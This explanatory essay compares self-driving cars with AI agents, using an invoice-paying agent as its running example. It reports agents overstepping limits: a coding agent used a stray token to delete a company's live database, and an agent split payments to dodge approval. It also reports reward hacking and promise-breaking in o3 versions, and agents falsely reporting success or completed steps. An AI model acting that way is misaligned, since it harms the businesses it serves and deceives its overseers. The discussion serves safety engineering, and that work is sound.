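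Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

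The late version had also broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so its ordinary behaviour matched what it did when it believed that only completion counted. The o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training, so these rates don't describe the product. They do support the premise that rewarding results can teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a particular misdeed may then change only what the model believes graders reward, and that the model may behave unpredictably where there is no grader, as in an accounts office.

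Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told groups of agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. That instruction comes close to redefining the task as passing the tests, so some of these agents may have been following it literally. This is a weaker excuse in the later rounds, when 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An invoice agent that consults last month's records could likewise copy a split payment, even one that an auditor had since marked as improper.

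### The slow car

The contrast between cars and agents is harder to draw when a language model drives the car. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, as drivers of a simulated car on a motorway. At each step the model received the car's speed and the time to collision in three lanes, then chose one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or idle (carry on unchanged). Under the prompt, the model had to put safety first and keep to about 30 metres per second if that was safe, and it could slow down when unsure.

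On one version of the road, Gemma finished 94% of its drives without a collision, compared with 79% for a conventional system trained by reward. But it averaged only about 20.5 metres per second and never changed lanes. When the car was doing 25 metres per second with six seconds clear ahead, both models chose to idle, although the prompt permitted speeding up with more than three seconds clear. This caution worked in the simulator because the other vehicles pulled ahead, leaving the slow car almost nothing to hit, whereas on a real motorway traffic would also be coming up behind it.

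These models misinterpreted their instructions by giving one far too much weight over another, perhaps because they reasoned poorly about the numbers. This looks like reward hacking if you see only the score, but nobody had trained the models on the score. The error appeared in a car with a fixed task and only five possible actions.

The conventional system learned from a reward that added points for speed and subtracted them for collisions. With more training, the share of its drives on the standard motorway without a collision rose from 63% to 89%, while its average speed fell from about 28.3 to 26.8 metres per second. That is a reasonable trade, but it depends on how the reward weights speed and collisions. If engineers set the collision penalty high enough and the speed reward low enough, the best strategy is to drive very slowly.

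Anvar and colleagues also used scores from the language models in training. When they added Gemma's scores to the reward, the car finished 95% of its drives safely at about 22.3 metres per second. When they gave Qwen's scores equal weight with the original reward, it drove at 27.8 metres per second and finished only 57% of its drives safely. A car trained by reward can therefore pick up the faults of the model that scores it, much as a language model can.

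Both machines can therefore have both faults. The number of available actions doesn't separate them, since even five actions over ten decisions allow nearly ten million sequences. They differ more in how widely a correction applies. Once engineers notice the slow car, they can add a measure of delay that will detect slow driving on every later trip. For an agent, a rule against split payments won't prevent the use of a borrowed password, and it may block a genuine instalment. Traffic law has gaps too, but most of them concern a vehicle's position and motion, which engineers can measure the same way on any road.

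The difference between a self-driving car and an agent is therefore largely one of degree, and the company deploying the agent controls much of it. An agent that can only pay approved invoices to registered suppliers is much like the car. Letting it read any mailbox, run commands and take requests from the whole office makes it far less like the car, because each new tool gives it ways to act that nobody considered when writing the rules.

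## What tools let an agent do, compared with steering and brakes

A car's designers decide once which outputs its software controls. These are the steering, throttle and brakes. Each command is a number within a fixed range, and physics limits its effect. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its tyres can accelerate it by at most 8 metres per second squared in any direction. Whatever the software commands, one second later the car will be inside a circle centred 10 metres ahead of where it started, with a radius of 4 metres (half the acceleration times the time squared). An engineer can draw that circle and check whether a pedestrian is inside it.

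Nobody can draw such a circle around a payment, because its only limits are those somebody builds into the tool. Without them, an agent can send 18,400 euros as easily as 1,840, to an account anywhere in the world, and its last payment doesn't limit its next one.

### Action interfaces

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools into perception, reasoning and action, which closely match sensors, processing and actuators. Stein also separated narrow tools, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as one that operates a computer's mouse. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage, mainly because of general-purpose tools. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which don't show whether an agent called the tool.

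The invoice agent could make its payment through any of the last three interfaces in this table.

| Interface | One command | What it can do | What software can check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | An angle | Turn the car, within the tyres' grip | Whether the new path hits a detected object |
| Payment tool | Account, amount, reference | Send one payment | Each field, against the invoice and the supplier register |
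| Mouse and keyboard | A click at a point on the screen | Whatever the screen offers | Very little, without knowing what is displayed at that point |
| Command line | A line of text | Almost anything a program can do | Some dangerous patterns, but not the effect of every command |

Robotics engineers face a similar choice. Hu points out that they can let a controller command a position, a velocity or an acceleration, and that each option makes some movements easy to express and others awkward. A command line would probably let an agent repair a broken spreadsheet, which it can't do with only a payment tool.

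*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that a well-designed interface narrows what an agent can do and lets software check whether its outputs are reasonable. It also warns that a label can hide a tool's effect, giving the example of a tool called "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. The model receives only the tool's description, so it cannot detect the mismatch before the first call.

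A general-purpose tool can also let an agent bypass the limits on a narrow one. If the payment tool rejects orders above 1,500 euros but the agent also has a command line, the limit holds only if the agent can't reach the payment service from there.

### Measuring the result of a command

A steering controller needs feedback, as Hu argues, because the wheels may not turn as far as it commands. If a worn steering mechanism turns the wheels only 90% as far as commanded, a 10-degree command turns them 9 degrees. An open-loop controller, which never measures the result, leaves them a degree short. A closed-loop controller measures the shortfall and adds it to the next command, so it commands 11 degrees and gets 9.9, then 11.1 and gets 9.99. Each cycle cuts the error to a tenth of its previous size, without the controller having to diagnose the fault.

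Many agents run commands open loop in Bash, a widely used command-line program. They wait for the complete output, so a program waiting for input can hang the whole run, as Kimi K3's graphics program did. Hu's remedy is to split the command into separate operations. The agent launches the program in a terminal that keeps running on its own, reads the terminal's contents when needed, and sends Control-C if it has to stop the program. The model can decide what to do next after each step.

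At present, people often check an agent's actions and correct them themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists why users interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing information or corrections. The second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Stopping a command doesn't reverse what it has already done. Suppose the agent interrupts a program that has converted 400 of a thousand invoices to another format. If the agent restarts the program from the beginning, it converts those 400 again. That wastes a few minutes, but if the program were making payments, the same mistake would cost the company money.

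### Retries that repeat a payment

A steering controller can safely repeat a command because the command specifies a position. Setting the wheels to 10 degrees twice leaves them at 10 degrees. Programmers call such a command idempotent. "Pay 1,840 euros" isn't idempotent, because running it twice pays 3,680 euros.

The difference matters when a request times out. The order may never have reached the payment service, it may have gone through with only the reply lost, or it may still be in transit. The agent receives the same error in all three cases.

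*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models over 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. It made requests fail in different ways and kept a ledger of what actually happened. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it 0.5% of the time, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, they repeated the action 56% of the time, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In these cases the agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived. When the network delivered one request twice without any error, the action was repeated 74% of the time.

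Li proves that a better model can't solve the problem of the delayed request by checking more carefully. If an agent always completes the payment within an hour when the original request is lost, it must send a second request within that hour. When the original request isn't lost but takes two hours to go through, the agent can't observe any difference before it sends the second request. It therefore sends that request, and the office pays twice.

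Waiting is reliable only if the delay has a known limit. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, allowing for delays of up to an hour produced the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, so a retry with the same key can't cause a second payment. When Li changed the services to accept a key with every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. The choice of harness made almost no difference.

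The results also show that bad feedback can lead to more repeated actions than no feedback. The stronger models repeated about 30% of the actions that they could check but that had no protection against repeats. They repeated 13% of the actions they couldn't check at all, because they usually asked a human operator instead. Agents also reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action. The accounts office would therefore be more likely to find double payments in its bank statement than in the agent's reports.

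### Tools that read and change at once

An agent's mailbox tool is usually treated as a sensor, but using it can also change the mailbox. Opening an e-mail often marks it as read, and a colleague who works through the unread messages will then miss it. Car sensors rarely cause this kind of problem. A lidar's laser pulses, for example, don't move the pedestrian they detect.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools by whether a user could undo their effects. They warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the standard word for reading data, may still call a function that changes the data. During the review of the ratings, an AI assistant put the browser tool `browser_find` in the safest class because it overlooked the tool's option to save the output to a file.

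Fetching a web page can also disclose information, because the agent sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain an account number. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule to prevent such leaks. Once the agent has read something, the rule requires approval for any request that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have required it in 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, their rule would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule. But replaying recorded runs can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

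### Harmless calls in a harmful combination

Bellay and colleagues use the term "mosaic actions" for steps that look harmless individually but do harm together. For example, an agent can split a payment in two to stay under an approval limit, and a check that examines one call at a time will approve both halves.

Engineers in aviation and self-driving already have a method for finding such combinations, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They use it to look for accidents caused by the way parts interact, even when every part works as designed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. In the paper's example, a calendar agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send e-mail. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent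 moves the meeting with the user's consent, then reveals the appointment in the e-mail that tells colleagues about the change, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work correctly.

The analysis proceeds in steps:

1. List the people whom the agent can affect. Here they are the user and the other people invited to events.
2. Write down what each of them values and turn it into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely notice, so another is a late update.
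3. Find the behaviour that could cause each loss, such as including private details in an e-mail.
4. Decide which losses are serious enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that software can enforce.

Doshi and colleagues arrive at two rules. The first restricts where information can flow, so that an e-mail must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, including information derived from private data. The second governs the order of calls and requires the agent to send one e-mail to each person attending an event immediately after every change to it. Software outside the model would apply these rules by blocking some sequences of calls, requiring or allowing others, and asking the user about the rest. It would rely on labels that show what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy.

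To test the idea, the researchers described the system in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

The exhaustive search gives more assurance than a handful of test conversations, but it covered a formal model of the system, not a working agent. The protection also depends on correct labels. If the calendar labels the medical appointment as public, the rule won't stop the leak. The second rule also has Li's problem, because when an e-mail request times out, the software can't determine whether it has sent one message or none. Doshi and colleagues planned next to build software that enforces such rules on real tool calls.

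The same analysis can be used to set a rule for the accounts office. The loss is a large payment that only one person has reviewed, and it happens when one invoice is paid in a series of smaller payments. The software could add up all payments for each invoice number and require a second approver when the total exceeds 1,500 euros. This stops two payments of 920 euros for one invoice from going through with only one approver, without relying on the model's judgement. Genuine instalments that exceed the limit in total also go to a second approver, which the office wants for any large purchase.

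### Actions that add tools or permissions

A car has the same controls throughout a trip, but an agent with a command line can write a program and run it later, download someone else's program, or find a password that opens another system. Its initial list of tools may therefore omit much of what it can do by the end of a task.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that create their own tools and keep them for later tasks. Even agents built on leading models frequently created and reused tools with security flaws. A flaw may do no harm in the task the agent wrote the tool for. For example, a script that publishes office notices doesn't need to remove private details, but the agent could later use it to publish customer records.

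People also use AI to build tools for agents. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Much of this is probably developers using coding assistants rather than agents extending their own abilities during a task.

### Agents used as tools

Anthropic counts sending a message to another agent as an action, alongside running code. Suppose the invoice agent passes its payments to a separate payments agent. The payments agent has to interpret the request, choose how to carry it out, and perhaps use tools the invoice agent doesn't have, whereas a steering motor converts a number into an angle the same way every time. The invoice agent's record may show all of the payments agent's work as a single call.

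The reply is also weaker feedback than a measured steering angle. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that carries out only the first and last of five steps but reports completing all five. The invoice agent can check the payment service directly instead of relying on such a report.

Retries also become riskier. If a request to the payments agent times out and the invoice agent repeats it, the payments agent may treat the second message as a new job and attach a new idempotency key. Each key would then allow one payment, so the supplier would receive two.

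### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

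The agent needed an access token for this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Using the token, the agent deleted the volume with a single request that required no confirmation and, according to Crane, took nine seconds.

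The backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

Crane wrote that statement before anyone had recovered the data. Leib (2026) reported in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive and Crane were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. When Raghavan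 and Schneier retold the story in September, they wrote that the agent had deleted the database and all its backups, but did not mention the recovery.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The interface would have carried out the request whether or not that was the real cause.

Whether the deletion was irreversible depends on who was trying to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action completely:

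- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever took the action can put that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Railway's disaster backup met the first condition. The second wasn't met because PocketOS couldn't reach that backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. The third wasn't met because customers reached the rental counters on Saturday, before the database was restored. Restoring it brought back the reservations, but the firms had already spent a day working without them.

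Undoing a change can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since the agent's edit. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a further decision. PocketOS had resumed operating from its old backup, so someone would have had to merge any new bookings with the recovered data.

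Some actions can't be undone but can be partly remedied. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, and it classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if the remedy would cost too much. The accounts office can probably recover a duplicate payment from a regular supplier, but it won't get back money sent to a fraudster.

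Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic found that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5% of their 536 tools in the least reversible class. Both figures could be right, since agents may call those tools much less often than tools that only read. Both also rely on AI-assisted judgements, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings with AI help, only 75 matched the originals. Most of the rest moved to a less reversible class. Anthropic judged each call separately, so its figure would miss a series of reversible calls that together did lasting harm.

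In the PocketOS case, the effect of a deletion request depended on the interface. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once, while Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same kind of deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface now have the same 48-hour delay.

An accounts office that uses an agent to pay suppliers can hold the agent's payment orders until the evening and cancel any that are wrong. Car engineers have no equivalent, because nobody can postpone the effects of a collision. Holding the orders means that some suppliers are paid a few hours later and that somebody has to check the queue before the orders go out.

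## Guards, operating limits and safe stops

In engineering, a guard is a component that checks a proposed action and can block or replace it. For example, an office that holds its agent's payment orders until the evening needs somebody to check them, and a software guard can do part of that checking before each order goes out. Self-driving cars have guards, stated limits on where they may drive, and a way to stop when they can't continue. Writers on AI safety have proposed all three safeguards for agents.

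### How a guard works in a car

Waymo's validation layer is a guard that checks every path before the car follows it. According to Waymo, the layer compares each path with hard physical constraints and traffic law, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it isn't a short list of hand-written rules. The company gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how often it does so needlessly.

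In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) give figures for a simpler guard in a simulator. They attached it to TransFuser v6, a trained network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into driving commands, without changing the network. Each command x₀ consists of u, which is positive for throttle and negative for braking, and s, which controls steering. Both are numbers between −1 and 1. Four of the guard's rules limit u to account for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth rule narrows the range of s as the car goes faster.

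The red-light rule starts with the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line:

v_stop = √(2 × a × d)

Here a is the braking rate and d is the distance to the line, less a safety margin. The rule then compares this with the car's actual speed v:

u ≤ (v_stop − v) / v_comfort

The constant v_comfort converts a difference in speed into a command. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with 8 metres left, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It could stop from 8 metres per second, so it is going 2 metres per second too fast. With a constant of 5, the limit on u is −0.4. If the network proposes 0.3, which would speed the car up, the guard replaces it with −0.4 and leaves the steering alone. If the network already proposes −0.6, the guard changes nothing. In general, the guard chooses the command closest to the proposed one from the set C of commands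 that all five rules allow:

x* = the x in C with the smallest ‖x − x₀‖²

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and hazard, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training and the other changes them. The success rate in this table is the percentage of routes completed cleanly. The driving score measures progress along the route, with deductions for infractions, and the harmonic mean combines the two measures.

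| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

The researchers' advertised 15% improvement is relative and amounts to 10.6 percentage points. On unfamiliar scenes, the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. But the guard made the car slower. Infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. On familiar routes the guard did slightly more harm than good, because it can only remove commands from a network that already drives well there. The harm was larger on a second benchmark of familiar scenarios, where the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

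The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves. Chance could easily explain a one-point difference, but less easily a gain of more than ten points.

The guard has two limits that also matter for agents. It relies largely on the network's list of detected objects, so it can miss a pedestrian that the network missed. Radar partly makes up for this, because the guard treats any solid object on the planned path as an obstacle. In one test, the network drove at a painted wall it had mistaken for open road, and the guard intervened. The guard also can't plan. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, no allowed command remained and the guard could only stop the car. The simulator recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road an oncoming driver would have to avoid the stationary car.

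### What a guard can check for the invoice agent

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommends a similar arrangement for agents in *Agent Safety is a Box*. A layer of exact rules outside the agent limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. The agent's environment blocks every network connection except the one to a gateway, which applies the rules to each call. In one example, an agent may refund no more than the purchase price, and only once per order, so refunds can't exceed what customers paid, whatever a malicious message gets the model to request. Amazon sells a gateway of this kind, so Brooker has an interest in the idea, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

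The accounts office could give its gateway three rules for payments:

- the account number must appear in the supplier register under that supplier's name;
- the amount must match the approved amount for that invoice, and nobody must have paid the invoice already;
- the employee must have permission to order payments, and a second person must have approved any purchase above 1,500 euros.

These rules would stop a payment of 18,400 euros when the correct amount is 1,840, and a payment to a forged account. They work only if the agent can't change the records they rely on. An agent that can add suppliers to the register can bypass the first rule. The second rule needs a record of earlier payments, and that record is easy to leave out. Brooker's sample code, for instance, allows any refund below 500 and doesn't count refunds, so by itself it would permit several for the same order.

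A payment can pass all three rules and still be a mistake. The chairs may have arrived with broken legs, or the manager may have approved the wrong invoice. The office could add a rule that requires a delivery record, but that record might list the broken chairs as delivered. To check whether paying is right, a guard would have to take into account why the office buys things and when it would rather withhold the money, so it would need much the same judgement as the agent it is checking.

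Responding to a fault is also easier for the car's guard. It can substitute the nearest allowed command, because slightly more braking is usually acceptable. This doesn't work for payments. If the agent requests 1,840 euros and the limit is 1,500, paying 1,500 would leave part of the invoice unpaid. The guard has to block the payment or refer it to a person, and either choice takes up someone's time.

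Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can cover everything, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The office can check whether the employee may order payments before the agent reads anything. It can check the account number only after the agent has read the e-mail, and whether the payment service is responding normally only while the order is going through. They propose a separate layer for each stage, with the chance of a safe run given by

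P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here p₂ is the probability that the second layer works given that the first did, and p₃ is the probability that the third works given that the first two did. If any of the three probabilities is 90%, the result can't exceed 90%.

Nobody can fill in these numbers reliably yet. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so the usual statistical methods don't work, and that each new version of the model has to be measured again. Their claim that three layers are necessary is weaker than it sounds, because they accept that one component could contain all three stages. Their argument does establish that the office has to check at three different times.

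### Safe models or safe systems

How much a guard can do depends on how much of the system is AI. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything." It places self-driving cars, which have plenty of conventional engineering around their AI, near the first end. Engineers treat the AI as an untrusted black box and check it from outside.

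Systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, are further along. Because engineers know the purpose, they can list the possible harms and work out how reliable the system has to be. Systems that are mostly a general language model in a thin wrapper come next, and people tend to expect the model itself to prevent harm. The far end has general models that can act, for instance by pressing buttons on a screen, and that do almost any work a person does at a computer.

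The invoice agent has features of both ends of this continuum. Its main component is a general language model, but it has one purpose, and the office can list what might go wrong. A company can therefore move an agent back towards the car's end by narrowing its purpose. Cars have moved the other way, as trained networks have replaced separate components, and Waymo's guard now uses AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a guard to use AI, provided that it differs from the AI it checks.

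They conclude that engineers should stop trying to align models and should build systems that use AI safely. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For a system that can do serious harm, testing alone can't show that failures are rare enough. Engineers also need to understand how the system works.
2. Nobody understands the inside of a large trained model that well.
3. Further training suppresses harmful outputs imperfectly, because a model has a huge number of defects that are each rare.
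4. Assurance therefore has to come from outside the model, ideally from simpler components that engineers do understand.

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the usual target for critical computer-controlled systems as less than one failure in a billion demands.

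Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that a model can do what people intend and still be unsafe. For example, a car might be intended to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross into a lane if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve hard. A perfectly aligned car would do both if its designers had thought of both, but Khlaaf argues that somebody has to look for the safety requirement separately.

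The argument for guards is weakest where agents are most useful. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that at the far end of the continuum it is hard to specify a correct result or check for one. They expect that checking a language model's work will often take more AI. Their longer report relies increasingly on resilience there, the ability to recover after a failure, but they acknowledge that this doesn't directly work for irreversible failures.

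Training seems to have already changed how models behave. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on quitting in which GPT-5 scored 1.78 for safety on a scale from 0 to 3, and GPT-4o scored 0.89. Both had the same basic instructions and simulated tools, and neither had a guard. Gray Swan's cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so the choice of model matters there too. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training, since newer models are also more capable in general. Even a rate of 0.8%, which is excellent compared with other agents, means one run in 125, and that is far too frequent if failures must be as rare as one in a million.

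A more direct test would compare two versions of one model, one with much more safety training than the other, running each with and without a guard. The tasks should be new to both versions and include attacks designed for that guard. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, the guard will prevent most serious failures with either version, and some failures on unfamiliar tasks will persist despite the extra training. If training is the better approach, those failures will keep declining with more training, and most of the remaining ones will be mistakes that nobody could have written a rule for.

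The test should also record whether the model and the guard fail on the same cases. When each misses one bad payment in 100, both will miss the same one in 10,000 if their errors are unrelated, but as many as one in 100 if the errors share a cause. Huyut's simulated bank gives reason to worry about shared errors, because its reviewer, a second call to the same model, reduced violations overall but didn't help with the miscounted withdrawal deadlines.

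In the accounts office, the two approaches mostly deal with different failures. Three exact rules protect the money better than any amount of training could, but only the model can detect that an e-mail about "the usual chairs" doesn't make sense. Bloomfield and Rushby are milder on this in their longer report than in their position paper, and say that both perspectives have merit when people apply them well.

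### Operational design domains

A car's guard can rely on fixed rules partly because the car drives only in certain conditions. Its operational design domain states those conditions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft United Nations regulation, lists what a manufacturer must describe:

- the geographic limits;
- the types and condition of the roads, and their speed limits;
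- the weather and lighting;
- the other road users and the traffic.

Every safety claim applies only within the car's operating domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, and the manufacturer has to show only that it is safe where it will drive. UN News (2026) reports that the regulation also requires manufacturers to keep monitoring how their vehicles perform on real roads, and requires the driving to be at least as good as a competent human's.

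Engineers may not have foreseen every situation within a car's stated domain. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep meeting situations they aren't prepared to handle. California banned them from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

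The episode also shows why a domain is useful. The regulator could withdraw freeways from it while the service continued on local streets. This restriction is easy to enforce because the car can check its planned route against a map for freeways.

Khlaaf proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general. Instead of roads and weather, they would cover five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and assets such as data and money. A company would use these categories to assess each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf thinks that without such a limit, a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its safety.

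Bensalem and colleagues let the limits change while the agent works. They add an "autonomy envelope", which sets the level of autonomy, the permitted tools and actions, and the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software removes that visit from the plan. A corridor is badly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may use it at a reduced speed.

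The invoice agent could have a domain and an envelope too. It might handle only invoices from registered suppliers, for up to 5,000 euros, on days when the register is up to date. Within those limits, it could make 20 payments before somebody reviews them. If the register hasn't had its daily update, the agent could still prepare payments but would need approval to send them. Ordinary software can check all of these conditions.

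Checking whether a request is inside the agent's domain is much harder when the task is open-ended. Suppose the employee writes "sort out the problem with the chair supplier." The problem might be a late payment, a refund or a threat of legal action, and nobody can tell until the agent has read the correspondence. The office could exclude legal matters, but an argument about broken chairs can become a legal matter partway through the e-mails. Recognising that change requires judging what the e-mails mean, so the boundary check may need a language model too.

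Engineers also lack a good measure of how far outside its domain an agent has gone. A car in slightly more rain than its domain allows is probably slightly less safe, and it can slow down. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees for agents to weaken gradually too, but they point out that nobody has a suitable measure of distance for language. Similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning, since "pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice" are nearly the same text, and two differently worded requests to pay may mean exactly the same thing.

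For these reasons it is easier to limit what an agent can do than what people may ask of it. The office can remove the command line or cap the payment tool, and software can enforce both limits exactly. The office will still have to accept that some requests are neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden, and that an agent with very few tools won't be able to solve many problems.

### Levels of automation and liability

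A car's level of automation also depends on its stated domain. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels. A Level 4 car drives itself only in certain conditions, and Level 5, the highest, removes that limit. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the scale to agents, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role.

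| Level | Cars (SAE) | Agents (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving | Acts only as its user dictates | No such level |
| 1 | One automated function | One automated task | Operator, who plans the work and asks for help |
| 2 | Several functions, with the driver engaged | Several tasks, with the user ready to take over | Collaborator, who shares the work |
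| 3 | All driving in certain conditions, with a driver on standby | Most tasks, with the user's input on critical decisions | Consultant, who gives advice when the agent asks |
| 4 | All driving in certain conditions, with no driver | All tasks in certain circumstances | Approver, who clears obstacles and signs off on risky actions |
| 5 | All driving in all conditions | All tasks without oversight | Observer, who can only watch or switch the agent off |

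A Level 4 car needs nobody in the driver's seat, but a Level 4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale still needs someone to approve consequential actions. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is, so the same invoice agent could ask about every payment or only about those above 1,500 euros. They also warn that approvers may stop paying attention and approve everything, in which case the office's Level 4 agent would work more like a Level 5 agent.

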